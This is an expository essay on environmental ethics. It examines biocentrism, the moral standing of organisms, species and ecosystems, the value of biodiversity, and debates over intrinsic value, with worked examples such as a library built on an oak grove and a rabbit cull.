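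- **Self-defence.** People may protect their lives and health from dangerous organisms, if they cannot reasonably avoid the danger and use the least harmful method.
- **Proportionality.** People may not sacrifice the basic interests of wild organisms to non-basic human interests that are incompatible with respect for nature.
- **Minimum wrong.** If a non-basic human interest is important and compatible with respect for nature, people may pursue it, but only in the way that wrongs the fewest organisms.
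- **Distributive justice.** When basic interests conflict, people should share land, water and other resources fairly with other living things.
- **Restitutive justice.** People who have harmed other living things should make amends in proportion to the harm.

The teaching notes *Priority Principles (and Duties) of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism* illustrate several of these with examples. In one, a town wants to build a library where 200 healthy oaks now stand.

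Self-defence does not apply here, because the oaks endanger nobody. It would apply if a rotten tree leaned over a playground, though the town should consider moving the swings before felling the tree.

Proportionality depends on what the town wants the land for. The notes give the example of killing elephants to make piano keys from their ivory, which treats the animals as mere material. Felling old oaks to make expensive ornaments might be similar. But a library serves education, which Taylor thinks people can pursue while respecting nature. Proportionality therefore does not rule out the library.

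The town must then satisfy the principle of minimum wrong. It should first look for a site without trees, such as a disused car park. If there is none, the architects could add a storey and move the entrance, so that the town fells 30 oaks instead of 200.

Distributive justice would be the main principle if people needed the land to grow food. They could use some of it but should leave a fair share for other organisms. Taylor also uses this principle to argue for a vegetarian diet, even though he thinks plants have the same worth as animals. Growing crops for people takes much less land than growing crops to feed livestock, so vegetarians leave more room for wild things.

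Finally, the town owes restitution for the 30 oaks. It could plant more oaks, or permanently protect a wood where they grow well, but neither would help the trees it has felled. A driver who kills a pedestrian does not compensate the victim by being kind to someone else. Such restitution makes more sense if the town has wronged a species or a wood, but Taylor bases the town's duties on the worth of individual organisms.

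Howie's *Human-Centered or Ecocentric Environmental Ethics?* describes the principles as forbidding people to harm organisms by killing them directly or destroying their habitat, yet the principles allow the town to do both. Taylor thinks that oaks have the same inherent worth as people, but no town could justify killing 30 people to build a library, even if its architects had done everything possible to reduce the number. Attfield considers Taylor's practical principles defensible but incompatible with his belief in equality between species. Taylor could reply that beings of equal worth are not always owed equal treatment. That may be true, but it is hard to see what their equality amounts to when their treatment differs this much.

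### Does anything have to matter to the oak?

Sentientists reject the biocentric argument. Joel Feinberg tied moral standing to having interests that someone could represent. He thought that interests require wants or aims, and that these require at least some awareness. Peter Singer held that if a being cannot suffer or enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account.

Tom Regan replied, in a 1981 paper in Attfield's anthology, that "interest" has two meanings. A child may take an interest in sweets, while eating vegetables is in her interest. Taking an interest in something requires a mind. But something can be *in* a being's interest simply because it would do that being good, as rain is good for an oak even though the oak takes no interest in it.

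Feinberg had accepted that conditions can be good or bad for plants, but he thought a plant's needs depend on functions people have given it. This is plausible for a Christmas tree that a farmer shapes to fit in a living room, but not for a wild oak. Goodpaster pointed out that human interests do not assign trees the task of growing. He also saw no difficulty in representing a tree's needs. Someone can tell a planning committee that a car park would cut off a tree's water, and the committee will understand that this would harm the tree even if it decides to build anyway.

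Sentientists would therefore do better to accept that oaks have a good but deny that having one gives oaks moral standing. The American philosopher William Frankena took this approach. He asked why he should not tear a leaf from a tree if the tree cannot feel anything. If tearing it off neither benefits nor harms any sentient being, he saw no more reason to respect the leaf's position than that of a stone in his driveway.

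Biocentrists reply that even people's interests do not all depend on what they feel or want. Attfield argues that health is often in a person's interest whatever that person desires, and the American philosopher Gary Varner has defended a similar view. For example, a tumour that a man does not know about, and that has caused no symptoms, already seems bad for him. Biocentrists argue that if unfelt harm can matter for a person, it can also matter for an oak.

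A sentientist can answer this easily, because the tumour may later cause the man pain or deprive him of years he would have enjoyed. A better test is whether a kidney infection harms a patient who has permanently lost consciousness but whose body still works. Someone who thinks it does has a reason to take the oak's good seriously. But many people would say that nothing can harm her any more, and that doctors who treat the infection do so out of respect for her earlier wishes or for her family's sake. Her case is closer to the oak's than the man's is, but people disagree about it for much the same reasons as they disagree about the oak.

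### If an oak, why not a wheelbarrow?

A car needs oil to run well, much as an oak needs water to grow well. If needing water gives the oak a good of its own, needing oil seems to give the car one too. Biocentrists usually answer that the car's needs are really its owner's. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls it a "central dogma of environmental ethics" that organisms differ from artefacts in this way.

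John Basl and another American philosopher, Ronald Sandler, have argued that the difference does not exist. They first argue that natural selection gives a plant's activities a purpose, even though the plant has no plans. Flowers produce nectar because their ancestors' nectar attracted pollinators, which helped those ancestors reproduce. The purpose of nectar is therefore to attract pollinators. On this account, something is good for a plant if it helps the plant achieve the ends for which selection preserved its parts.

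But designers also select parts for what they do. A wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because this allows a person to lift and push it. The argument then goes:

1. An oak has a good of its own because selection gave its parts their purposes.
2. Selection, by a designer, also gave a wheelbarrow's parts their purposes.
3. So a wheelbarrow has a good of its own.

Saying that an oak is alive and a wheelbarrow is not doesn't explain why the difference matters. Another answer is that living things respond to changes and repair themselves, but Basl and Sandler reply that some machines do this too. For example, a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates infected files.

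They also reject the answer that an artefact's purposes belong to its maker. In their example, parents arrange their daughter's genes and upbringing so that she will want to be a musician. If she does want this, the ambition is hers, even though her parents caused it. This example is not very helpful, because the daughter is conscious and owns the ambition by having it, while an artefact such as a wheelbarrow has no ambitions.

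Basl and Sandler's example of synthetic organisms is better. Suppose engineers build a bacterium with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. They chose all its purposes, and it feels nothing, but taking away its food seems just as bad for it as for a wild bacterium. So being designed does not prevent a thing from having a good of its own.

The bacterium is still very different from the wheelbarrow, because it takes in food and uses it to rebuild itself. A biocentrist could therefore say that anything that maintains itself in this way has a good, whatever its history. This would also avoid a strange consequence of Basl and Sandler's account. If a flower exactly like a wild one came into existence by pure chance, no process would have selected its parts, so on their account it would have no good, even though drought would wither it just as quickly. Basl and Sandler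 accept this result because they know of no better explanation of a plant's purposes.

Some philosophers have recently argued that if self-maintenance gives a thing a good of its own, then flames and hurricanes have one too, because they also keep themselves going for a time. A biocentrist can exclude flames by requiring that the thing also make and repair its own parts. This would not exclude a machine that could do the same, but Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines have a good of their own. Owe and colleagues also include artificial life in their survey of things that might have value for their own sake.

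Basl and Sandler instead accept that wheelbarrows have a good of their own. This does not commit them to worrying about the welfare of wheelbarrows, but it creates a problem for the second premise of the biocentric argument. If a wheelbarrow has a good of its own but obviously has no moral standing, then having a good is not enough for moral standing. Basl later argued that people should give up biocentrism. A biocentrist who uses self-maintenance as the test can avoid the problem about wheelbarrows, but still has to explain why we owe a self-maintaining thing anything.

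### From having a good to being owed something

O'Neill thinks the second premise fails even for living things. His gardener understands what is good for greenfly but can still think she should get rid of them. Scientists can find out what is good for the AIDS virus, but nobody thinks this gives them a duty to provide it. In general, the fact that something would be good for a thing does not imply that it ought to happen.

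Biocentrists can answer part of this. A woman who kills an attacker in self-defence need not deny that he had moral standing. In the same way, the gardener may think that greenfly count for something but her roses count for more. Taylor holds that other duties can override each of our duties to living things, and his principle of self-defence clearly allows doctors to fight the AIDS virus.

O'Neill, however, makes the stronger claim that the good of viruses should not count at all. When doctors eradicated smallpox, hardly anyone thought they had to weigh the loss to the virus against the human lives they would save. Some biologists deny that viruses are alive, but the Guinea worm, a parasite that grows inside people and emerges painfully through the skin, certainly is, and few people see anything to regret in the campaign to wipe it out. A biocentrist can reply that people fail to notice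 the loss because it is so small compared with the benefit. The biocentrist may be right, but still has to convince people that there is a loss, and the fact that the worm has a good is not enough on its own to do that, as Taylor agreed.

One way to close the gap is to add a general duty to produce as much good as possible for everything that has a good. O'Neill sees two problems with this. It is unclear how to compare the growth of an oak with that of a greenfly. The duty would also count things that should not count at all, such as the flourishing of dictatorships, which nobody should want. A utilitarian who values all pleasure has the same problem with a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty. O'Neill prefers instead to base the duty to care for nature on what makes a human life go well.

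Attfield understands Goodpaster as starting from beneficence, the part of morality that concerns doing good to others. If morality is largely about helping and not harming, then anything people can help or harm is a candidate for moral consideration. This explains why oaks, unlike stones, are candidates. But it does not show that oaks deserve consideration, because a sentientist can say that beneficence concerns only beings that can feel help or harm.

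According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, philosophers also disagree about what it means to owe a being consideration. Utilitarians think it means counting the being's interests when calculating which action is best. Others think it means having reasons to act for the being's own sake, which can conflict with that calculation. On either view, the biocentric argument needs a further premise, that the good of a living thing gives people some reason to protect it even if the thing feels nothing.

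The best evidence for this premise may come from cases like the last man felling an ordinary elm for no reason. Those who think he should leave it alone would probably be less troubled if he smashed a wheelbarrow that nobody would ever use again, which suggests that they treat the two kinds of good differently. But they may be thinking of the elm's beauty or age rather than what is good for it. A fairer comparison would use a living thing with little charm, such as a patch of mould on a wall. If they see nothing wrong with him scrubbing it off for no reason, the elm's good was probably not what moved them.

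### How much would an oak count?

People who accept that every living thing has moral standing may still reject Taylor's view that all have equal worth. Gene Spitler objected that equal worth would make killing wildflowers as bad as killing human beings. Taylor (1983) replied to this and other objections in *In Defense of Biocentrism* and maintained that his biocentric outlook was reasonable. But many biocentrists avoid the difficulty by holding that some living things count for more than others.

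Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, but he applies this principle only to beings that can feel. Attfield extends it to all living things. An oak has an interest in its health and growth. A dog has these interests and also an interest in avoiding pain. A person may also have friends, a career and hopes for the future. Where their interests are equal, they deserve equal consideration, but the person usually has more to lose.

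Varner ranked interests more explicitly. He put the biological interests of organisms without desires lowest, the satisfaction of desires above them, and the long-term projects that shape a human life highest. He thought that the death of a being with desires is generally worse than the death of one without. On his view, the oaks have moral standing, but the town can still build its library because the interests of the children who will read there rank higher.

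Unequal rankings have difficulties too. A course of antibiotics can kill billions of bacteria to save one patient. If each bacterium counts a little and these amounts add up, the bacteria might outweigh her. A ranking can prevent this if no number of lower interests ever outweighs a higher one. But if every desire ranks above every biological interest, a passing wish for a wooden ornament would justify felling an oak. Varner's rule about deaths does not have this result because it only compares one death with another, so it also gives no guidance about the ornament.

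Taylor might also object that rankings bring back human superiority under another name. Attfield can reply that he is comparing what each being stands to lose, not how much each being is worth. A broken finger is usually a greater loss to a pianist than to a singer, but nobody concludes that the pianist is a superior person. This is a good answer when both beings have the same kind of interest. It is less clear how to compare a person's career with an oak's growth, since only people make the comparison and they all have projects of their own. One could say that a person's loss is worse because it matters to the person, but this accepts much of the sentientist's view about what makes a loss important.

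It is easier to believe that an oak's good matters if it matters only a little, but then it will less often change what people should do. On Attfield's or Varner's view, the oak's good will rarely outweigh an important human interest. It could still decide a case in which people have little at stake, such as whether the architects should move the library's entrance a few yards to save a tree that nobody would miss.

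## Species, ecosystems and biodiversity

A theory that counts only the good of individual organisms gives a rare plant no more weight than a common one, but conservationists do give it more. Beggar's ticks, for example, are nuisance weeds with clinging seeds that grow through much of the United States, but one species that lives on tidal shores is increasingly endangered. Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, observes that it looks much like the others and that people might be glad to see it go. A plant of either kind dies if someone pulls it up, so if only the good of each plant mattered, a warden who could save just one would have no reason to choose the endangered one.

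Conservationists also kill some living things to save others. The teaching notes *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)* describe an island where people killed hundreds of rabbits to protect a plant once thought extinct. They also report that the National Park Service lets hundreds of elk starve every year but would step in if as many grizzly bears were dying. A sentientist can defend some culls, for instance when rabbits would otherwise strip an island bare and then starve. But if the rabbits could have lived well without the rare plant, a sentientist has little reason to shoot them. A biocentrist has little more reason, since other plants would grow in its place. Unless people have enough to gain from the plant, either the cull is wrong or something besides individual organisms matters. Wildlife managers do carry out such culls, but they may be mistaken, so their practice doesn't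 settle which is true.

### Three possible bearers of value

People who look for value beyond individuals may find it in a species, an ecosystem or biodiversity. A species is a line of organisms connected by descent. An ecosystem consists of the living things in a place and the soil, water and air they interact with. Biodiversity is the variety of living things. For simplicity, Morrow measures it by roughly the number of species in a region or on Earth. It is a property of the region or of Earth, much as a mix of ages is a property of a town.

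An argument for protecting species, ecosystems or biodiversity may not justify protecting the other two. A forest can often survive the loss of one beetle species if another fills the same role, so a duty to protect the forest need not include a duty to protect the beetle. If wolves vanish from one valley but survive elsewhere, the valley loses biodiversity although no species has died out. Goats that people bring to an island increase its number of species, at least until their grazing drives a plant species extinct. Someone who cared only about that number would have no objection to the goats before then.

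Value also does not pass automatically from parts to wholes, or from wholes to their properties. Even if every organism in a marsh has final value, showing that the marsh does too requires a further argument. And as Morrow points out, a person could have duties to a community without having any duty to its ethnic diversity or its mix of ages.

### The land ethic

Leopold's *land ethic* is the best-known attempt to put the ecological community before its individual members. He judged actions by whether they protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, which for him included soils and waters as well as plants and animals. Sagoff, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, asks whether Leopold meant a moral community, whose members owe one another consideration, or an ecological one, whose members may do no more than eat, shelter and fertilise one another.

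The philosopher Roberta Millstein has tried to connect the two. As Morrow summarises it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have duties to their human communities because the members depend on one another.
2. People depend in a similar way on the other members of the land community, which also depend on them.
3. So people have duties to the land community.

But mutual dependence does not always create duties. A fisherman depends on his boat, and the boat depends on his repairs to stay afloat, yet he owes it nothing. A defender of Leopold can say that the land community, unlike the boat, is full of living things. But then the duties may be owed to those living things and not to the community. The same doubt arises about human communities, since a duty to a town may be just a set of duties to its present and future residents.

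### Why Rolston thinks extinction is worse than killing

Rolston thinks a species matters more than its members, but some biologists have doubted that species are real enough for anyone to have duties to them. Darwin thought that people apply the term arbitrarily, for convenience, and taxonomists still revise their classifications. If a duty to a species depended on its classification, taxonomists could end the duty by changing a label, which would be strange. Botanists disagree about whether two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, are separate species. The Mexican duck came off the endangered list when ornithologists decided it was a kind of mallard.

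Rolston replies that a species is a lineage, which exists whatever people call it. Like a mountain, it can be real even if its edges are vague. This seems right, but it makes the official list of species less important. If lineages are what matter, a distinct population of ducks may be worth protecting even if it is only a variety of mallard.

His argument for protecting species can then be put like this:

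1. A species keeps a form of life going for thousands or millions of years, as its members die and others replace them.
2. When one organism dies, this process usually continues. When the last one dies, it stops, and nothing further can evolve from that line.
3. So to destroy a species is to destroy more than its members.
4. If people need a justification for killing an organism, they need a much stronger one for destroying a species.

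Rolston calls extinction a kind of "superkilling", but he allows that other duties can override the duty to prevent it in the case of pests and disease organisms.

Extinction destroys more than the lives of a species' last few members, but it doesn't follow that what is lost had final value. When the last copy of an old telephone directory burns, the directory itself is lost along with the copy, and that may not matter at all. Rolston therefore needs the further premise that forms of life are good. He holds that on the whole they are, and that people should respect the creative process that produced them. Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, rejects a similar argument about ecosystems, because a thing that produces something valuable may be valuable only as a means.

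Because Rolston respects the process, he also thinks people have no duty to save a species that is dying out naturally. About 98 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. In nature, other species usually take their place, whereas a species that people destroy typically leaves no successor. He compares natural extinction to a natural death, and extinction caused by people to murder. But people also try to prevent natural deaths, for example by calling an ambulance when a stranger has a heart attack, so the comparison does not by itself show that they have no duty to save a species that is dying out naturally.

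The Devils Hole pupfish is a good test of Rolston's view. Earthquakes left only about 20 of the fish in 2025. If the species had then died out, its extinction would have been natural, unless people had already weakened the population. If it would have been natural, Rolston's view implies that the biologists who released captive-raised fish were not fulfilling a duty to the species, though they may have had duties to other people. Anyone who thinks the biologists owed the pupfish this help must value the species itself, and not just the evolutionary process that produced it.

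### Ant colonies and their ants

If a species or an ecosystem had a good of its own, it might qualify for moral standing in the way biocentrists think an oak does. O'Neill argues that collectives can have such a good and that it can differ from the good of their members. A colony of ants may flourish only if most of its ants die. An ecosystem may depend on many of its animals being eaten, which does those animals no good. Rolston gives similar examples for species, such as forest fires, which kill aspens but also clear the ground for new ones. Without fires, the species would die out.

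One could reply that the fire is good for the aspens that will grow afterwards, so the supposed conflict between a species and its members is between its present and future members. This explains the aspens quite well, but not all of O'Neill's examples. A bureaucracy can flourish for centuries without doing its clerks any good, and a workers' cooperative may beat its competitors only because its members give up things they want.

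The bureaucracy example also shows why this argument is limited. Few people think they should help a bureaucracy flourish for its own sake. O'Neill agrees that having a good is not enough, whether for a collective or a greenfly. There must be some other reason to want that kind of thing to do well.

### Do ecosystems have goals?

The philosopher Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that ecosystems fail at an earlier stage, because they probably have no goals. He distinguished a system's goals from the by-products of what its parts do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its purpose, because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped well. When a forest grows back after a fire, each seedling grows towards the light because its ancestors left more offspring by doing so. But the forest's ability to recover was not inherited from earlier forests that recovered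 well and so produced more forests. Its recovery is a by-product of what thousands of plants do for themselves.

This objection affects ecosystems more than ant colonies. Most worker ants leave no offspring, but a colony that feeds and defends itself well can produce more queens to found new colonies. Selection can therefore shape how a colony works. Cahen allowed that ecosystems might also have goals if selection acted on whole communities in this way, but he thought mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory gave little support for such selection. His point also counts against Rolston's claim that a species defends itself by reproducing. Selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, whether or not this helps the species to last.

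An ecocentrist could drop the appeal to selection and say that an ecosystem has a good because it maintains itself. But Partridge's desert lake also tends to keep a steady level, and hardly anyone thinks this gives the lake a good. Rolston considers the related objection that an ecosystem's apparent harmony is only a struggle between organisms, such as black walnut trees that poison nearby plants. He answers that the system limits what its members can do. That is true, but prices also limit what shopkeepers can do, and it does not follow that a market has a good of its own.

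### Boundaries and health

It is often unclear where an ecosystem ends. The pool in Devils Hole shares its groundwater with wells on the Cappaerts' land, so one could draw the boundary around the rock shelf, the cavern or a much larger area. Conservationists can usually agree on a rough boundary for a given purpose, so this is not a decisive objection.

It is harder to say what would be good for an ecosystem than for an oak. O'Neill judges an oak by what is normal for oaks, but ecosystems do not always develop towards one normal state. Morrow cites research showing that the same land can develop in several ways, depending on disturbances, chance and which species arrive. When key species disappear, a prairie may turn into a forest instead of collapsing. This is bad for the grasses and good for the trees, but it is unclear whether the ecosystem has fallen ill, died or merely changed.

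Newman makes a similar point about the word "healthy". Ecologists may use it to mean that an ecosystem is stable or recovers well from damage, but these facts about how the system works do not show that anything in it is better off. Leopold's standard of stability has the same weakness, because a pond choked with algae might be very stable. His other standards, integrity and beauty, might rule out the pond, but beauty again raises the question of who is looking. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, discusses a broader challenge that draws on the philosopher Wayne Sumner's work on welfare and also applies to organisms and species.

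These objections count against the claim that ecosystems have moral standing because they have a good of their own, but they do not show that ecosystems lack final value. A painting has no goals and cannot be ill, yet people may value it for its own sake.

### Sacrificing individuals

In 1980 Callicott made Leopold's principle the supreme rule of ethics. He held that only the community of living things had final value and that its members mattered only for what they contributed to it. On this view, people were required to kill a white-tailed deer if doing so would protect the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, to be consistent, the view must apply equally to human beings, who also belong to the community. Tom Regan condemned this disregard for the rights of individuals as "environmental fascism".

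Callicott then revised his theory to hold that communities and their members both have final value, and he added two rules for settling conflicts between duties. Duties that come from older and closer communities, such as a family or a town, take priority over those from newer and more impersonal ones. Duties based on stronger interests take priority over those based on weaker ones.

These rules can conflict. Suppose a town wants to drain a marsh to build a golf course. The rule about close communities favours the townspeople, but the rule about interests seems to favour the marsh, since golf is not a vital need. The philosopher Norva Lo noted that Callicott therefore needs another rule to decide which has priority, and that he usually gives priority to the stronger interest. Callicott later followed this suggestion, though he warned against expecting too much precision.

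The revised theory protects people from the original rule, but it makes the rabbit cull harder to justify. The rabbits have a strong interest in staying alive, and the plant species or the island's ecosystem would need a stronger one to outweigh it. The objections about goals and health make it doubtful that either has interests at all. Callicott could say that he uses "interests" loosely, to cover whatever is at stake, but he would still have to explain why the loss of the plant is worse than the deaths of hundreds of rabbits.

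Regan's charge does not apply to everyone who values wholes. An ecocentrist can believe that a forest has final value and also that each person has rights that nobody may violate for the forest's sake.

### Morrow's case for biodiversity

Morrow avoids many of these difficulties by claiming less. She argues that biodiversity has final value in a weak sense, meaning that it is valuable, or that people value it, for reasons other than its usefulness. This does not imply that its value is objective or that it has moral standing. She finds it very implausible that biodiversity has moral standing, partly because biodiversity is a property. Some philosophers object that only individual things can have value of their own, not variety itself. Morrow replies that this may be true of the value that gives persons moral standing, but that people can value beauty or variety for its own sake.

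She thinks usefulness is a risky basis for protecting biodiversity. Many species could be replaced in their ecosystems by others, and ecologists still disagree about how much people depend on the sheer number of species. By contrast, nobody has to wait for their findings to see that the variety of life is complex, beautiful, interesting and hard to replace. Morrow takes these features as signs that it has final value. An anthropocentrist can reply that beauty and interest are benefits to people, so these signs are not conclusive, and Morrow does not say they are. She adds another argument, which goes roughly like this:

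1. Many people, including conservation biologists, sincerely believe that biodiversity has final value.
2. There is nothing objectionable about valuing biodiversity in this way.
3. If many people sincerely believe that something has final value, and there is nothing objectionable about valuing it in this way, people should collectively treat it as having final value.
4. So people should collectively treat biodiversity as having final value.

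The opening premise is plausible, though Morrow's evidence for it is limited. She cites international reports, a survey of conservation biologists, and her own conversations with students and acquaintances. The condition about objectionable values is meant to exclude cases such as a widespread belief in racial purity.

It is hard to infer what is valuable from what people believe is valuable. Morrow argues that it would be unfair to ignore a value that many people hold while giving weight to others that are just as disputed, such as a nation's attachment to a symbolic animal. This is a good reason to count the views of people who love biodiversity, but an anthropocentrist can accept it out of fairness to them. A council should likewise consider residents' love of an old cinema, whether or not the cinema is worth loving. Morrow's definition obscures this problem. If being valued for its own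 sake is enough for intrinsic value, the conclusion adds little to the opening premise. If biodiversity must also be worth valuing, widespread belief only suggests that it is, as Morrow accepts on objectivist views.

Morrow also says that valuing biodiversity is praiseworthy because it shows care for nature, an interest in biology and good taste. But a collector of beer mats may also show curiosity and care, and nobody concludes from this that the public should pay to preserve beer mats. The comparison would seem unfair only if we already knew that biodiversity deserves this care.

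Her appeal to moral risk is more ambitious. She argues that people make a serious moral mistake if biodiversity has final value and they ignore it, whereas protecting it when it has none may waste money but need not be a moral mistake. She compares this to the treatment of animals that might be able to feel, where it is safer to be too kind than to risk ignoring their suffering.

The comparison with animals supports Morrow less than it seems to. People who wrongly ignore an animal's pain wrong the animal, but on Morrow's own view biodiversity cannot be wronged. Overvaluing biodiversity can also do harm beyond wasting money. If the variety of plants on the island had no final value, the people who shot the rabbits to preserve it may have killed hundreds of feeling creatures for nothing. Money spent on a rare plant might also have paid for a clinic. Morrow replies that decision-makers can count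 biodiversity and still consider such costs, whereas those who deny its value leave something out from the start. This is a fair reason to keep biodiversity under discussion, but it does not show that caution always favours it.

Morrow more easily answers an argument by the philosopher Donald Maier. Maier suggests that people who grow up in a world with fewer species will have values to match, and so will not miss what they never knew. Morrow observes that, by the same reasoning, people who grow up among many species will value them. The argument therefore gives us no reason to leave behind one world rather than the other.

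### The Conguillío Statement

In February 2024, scientists met in Chile's Conguillío National Park to discuss their professional responsibilities. In *The Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists*, Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues ask ecologists to "consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems" and to acknowledge that ecosystems and organisms need space and resources to thrive. They do not define intrinsic value or argue that ecosystems have it.

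In *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*, the ecologist Jonathan Newman (2025) considered two ways to defend the claim that they do. One is to show that ecosystems have value for much the same reasons as individual people do, which he found implausible. The other is to find a separate source of value in ecosystems. He thought this would fail unless people were prepared to give up their human ethics, because there was no principled way to settle conflicts between ecosystems and people.

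The latest version of the paper has a milder title and a more careful conclusion. Newman now accepts that people can value ecosystems for their own sake, in Morrow's weak sense, and that this gives those people some reason to protect them. But he thinks this reason depends on people's attitudes, and that destroying an ecosystem would wrong only the people who value it. To support duties that bind everyone, ecologists would need to show that ecosystems have objective value and moral standing. He doubts they can, because ecosystems have no consciousness, interests or welfare.

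Newman illustrates how values can conflict with the example of a rainforest reserve. Its managers ban hunting and clearing because they believe the forest has intrinsic value. But an Indigenous community has lived there for generations and depends on the forest for food and its way of life. If both the forest and the people matter for their own sake, the managers can't decide what to do from that fact alone. The forest's value makes little difference if the people's interests always come first, and anyone who thinks the forest should sometimes come first has to explain when and why.

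This shows that an appeal to intrinsic value cannot settle policy by itself, but the same is true of other values. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may come across a stranger who needs help on the way. Nobody has a complete formula for weighing promises against emergencies, but it doesn't follow that promises do not matter. Newman now says that people who believe in several sources of value may be right but must explain how to weigh them, which is more reasonable than the first version's claim that the approach will not work.

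Newman also ties binding duties too closely to objective value. An expressivist can reject objective value and still hold that everyone ought to protect the forest, including people who do not care about it. And someone who thinks a forest has objective value need not think it can be wronged, since final value is different from moral standing. Newman may still be right that the Statement needs a better defence, but it could be different from the one he asks for.

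How much defence it needs depends on how one reads it. One can "consider" a value without letting it override people's needs, and the first general responsibility on the list is to support a socially just distribution of wealth and resources. In *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises*, Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues (2026) describe the Statement as a working document and its central goal as taking care of nature, in which they include people. On this reading, weak final value may be all they need. But Newman has a point about the word "thrive", which suggests that things can go well or badly for the ecosystem itself. He concludes that intrinsic value should serve as "a topic of argument, not as a premise of policy".

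Morrow would give it a larger role, as one consideration among others in deciding what to protect, but she says that rescuers at a burning art museum should save the people before the paintings. The rabbits are a harder case for her because she tentatively accepts that only beings that can feel have moral standing, so the rabbits have it and the island's variety of plants does not. To defend the cull, she would have to say that people may sometimes kill animals that have moral standing to preserve something that has none. Many people seem to accept this when museums trap mice to protect their collections, but they may not agree that a rare weed is worth as much as a painting.

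## Caring for nature for its own sake as part of a human life

A botanist who has tended a rare weed for twenty years cares about the plant itself, and looking after it has become part of her life. She gets no use from it, and she may have no opinion about whether it would matter in a world without people. Some philosophers think ethics should start from attitudes like hers, and that people should not have to choose between what is useful to them and what is valuable apart from them.

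### The complaints against intrinsic value

Environmental *pragmatists* judge ideas largely by whether they help people deal with practical problems. Several of them, including Norton, Light and the American philosopher Anthony Weston, have urged their colleagues to stop talking about intrinsic value. McShane groups their objections, and those of the Canadian philosopher Bruce Morito, into three claims about intrinsic value: that it isolates things from one another, that it depends on doubtful metaphysics, and that it is unnecessary.

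The complaint about isolation starts from ecology. Living things depend on one another, so it seems odd to defend them by claiming that each has a value it would keep if it were alone. Weston also rejected the old argument that a chain of means must end in something good in itself. He pictured values as a web in which each supports others and none has to justify all the rest. For example, a woman may walk to stay healthy, want her health so that she can garden, and value gardening partly because it gives her the energy to walk.

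Morito (2003) argues in *Intrinsic Value* that Western philosophers developed the concept of intrinsic value to set persons apart from everything else, and that it serves even persons badly. If reasoning is what has value in itself, a person is only a vessel for it, and an equally good reasoner could take her place. People also don't respect all good reasoning. An officer who coolly calculates how many civilians a raid will kill may reason very well without earning respect for it. Morito concludes that reasoning earns respect only within a community that cares about right and wrong.

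Morito thinks the concept does more harm when philosophers extend it to other living things. He reads Taylor as giving every creature a right to life, so that eating always violates a right, even when hunger justifies it. Taylor did not claim that plants or animals have moral rights, but Morito could make the same complaint about Taylor's talk of wrongs. If every meal involves a wrong, morality seems to conflict with the way all animals live.

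Morito would rather see persons as "loci of valuational activity", places in a network where values meet and change. He points out that an engineer finds and uses the strength steel already has, rather than giving it that strength. This shows that a thing's usefulness depends on what the thing is like, which few people would deny. But the idea of a network does not help anyone choose between a ranch and a fish, since both belong to it.

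The complaint about metaphysics applies mainly to the kind of objective value Rolston defends. The remaining complaint is practical. Light thinks the public responds better to arguments about human well-being, and Norton worries that economists will ignore philosophers who reject the assumption that all value is value to people. In *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics*, Callicott (2002) replies that pragmatists are wrong to think environmental ethics has had little effect on policy.

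### McShane on ways of caring

McShane answers all three complaints by starting with how people value things. They usually do so in a particular way, such as by loving, respecting, admiring or feeling awe at something, and several of these attitudes concern the thing itself. If a man said he loved you but valued you only for reminding him of somebody else, you would doubt that he loved you. McShane thinks that calling something intrinsically valuable means saying it deserves one of the attitudes that concern the thing itself.

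She illustrates the point with Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who cares about money for its own sake and about people for their use, when it should be the other way around. We can't explain his mistake without distinguishing between these two ways of caring.

People can make a similar mistake about nature. The writer David James Duncan described falling in love with the Blackfoot River, and grieving when loggers cleared the land around it and silt filled the water. An economist might put a fair price on the river and still miss what Duncan lost. McShane thinks purely economic assessments can be right about *how much* to value nature but wrong about *how* to value it.

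How people should care about a thing also affects how they should treat it. A museum may seal the *Mona Lisa* behind plastic and try to stop it from changing, but it would be terrible to treat a daughter that way. Similarly, awe at an ancient forest may be a reason to leave it alone, while love for a damaged one may be a reason to replant it.

This account does not treat things as isolated from one another. Duncan could love the river for its own sake while knowing that it depended on the forest around it, and relations require things to relate. McShane also agrees with VanDeVeer that things with intrinsic value need not outweigh merely useful ones. The account leaves open whether anything could deserve care in a world without valuers.

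McShane answers those who consider intrinsic value unnecessary by arguing that ethics covers more than policy. Two theories might both support protecting the Rocky Mountains, while one implies that it makes sense to love them and the other implies that such love is a kind of mistake. This is a good reply for anyone asking how to feel about mountains, but a pragmatist who only wants to get a law passed can accept it and still campaign without mentioning intrinsic value.

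McShane makes a convincing case that people need the concept of intrinsic value, but her argument does not settle which things have such value. Nature writers amply show that people love rivers and mountains, but people also love cars, so being loved is not enough to show that a thing has intrinsic value. McShane accepts that a complete theory would have to explain which features make a thing deserve each attitude.

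### O'Neill's argument from friendship

O'Neill argues that a greenfly or an oak has a good of its own, but that nobody has to promote a thing's good just because it has one. He finds a separate reason to care for living things in friendship, drawing on Aristotle's account of the good life.

Someone who helps a friend only in the hope of a favour in return is not a good friend. In the best friendships, people care about each other for their own sake. Having such friendships is part of living well, rather than a means to it in the way that medicine is a means to health. An egoist who asks what he would gain from having friends therefore has too narrow an idea of what is worth gaining. Caring about a friend for her own sake does not conflict with living well oneself.

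O'Neill thinks the best case for an environmental ethic has the same form:

1. People have reason to live good human lives.
2. Caring about something for its own sake can be part of a good life, as friendship shows.
3. Caring about many living things for their own sake is part of a good life.
4. So people have reason to care about many living things for their own sake.

He says "many" because he does not think people should promote the good of viruses. On this view, the last man who destroys a forest lives a worse life than he could, because he fails to recognise the good of anything around him.

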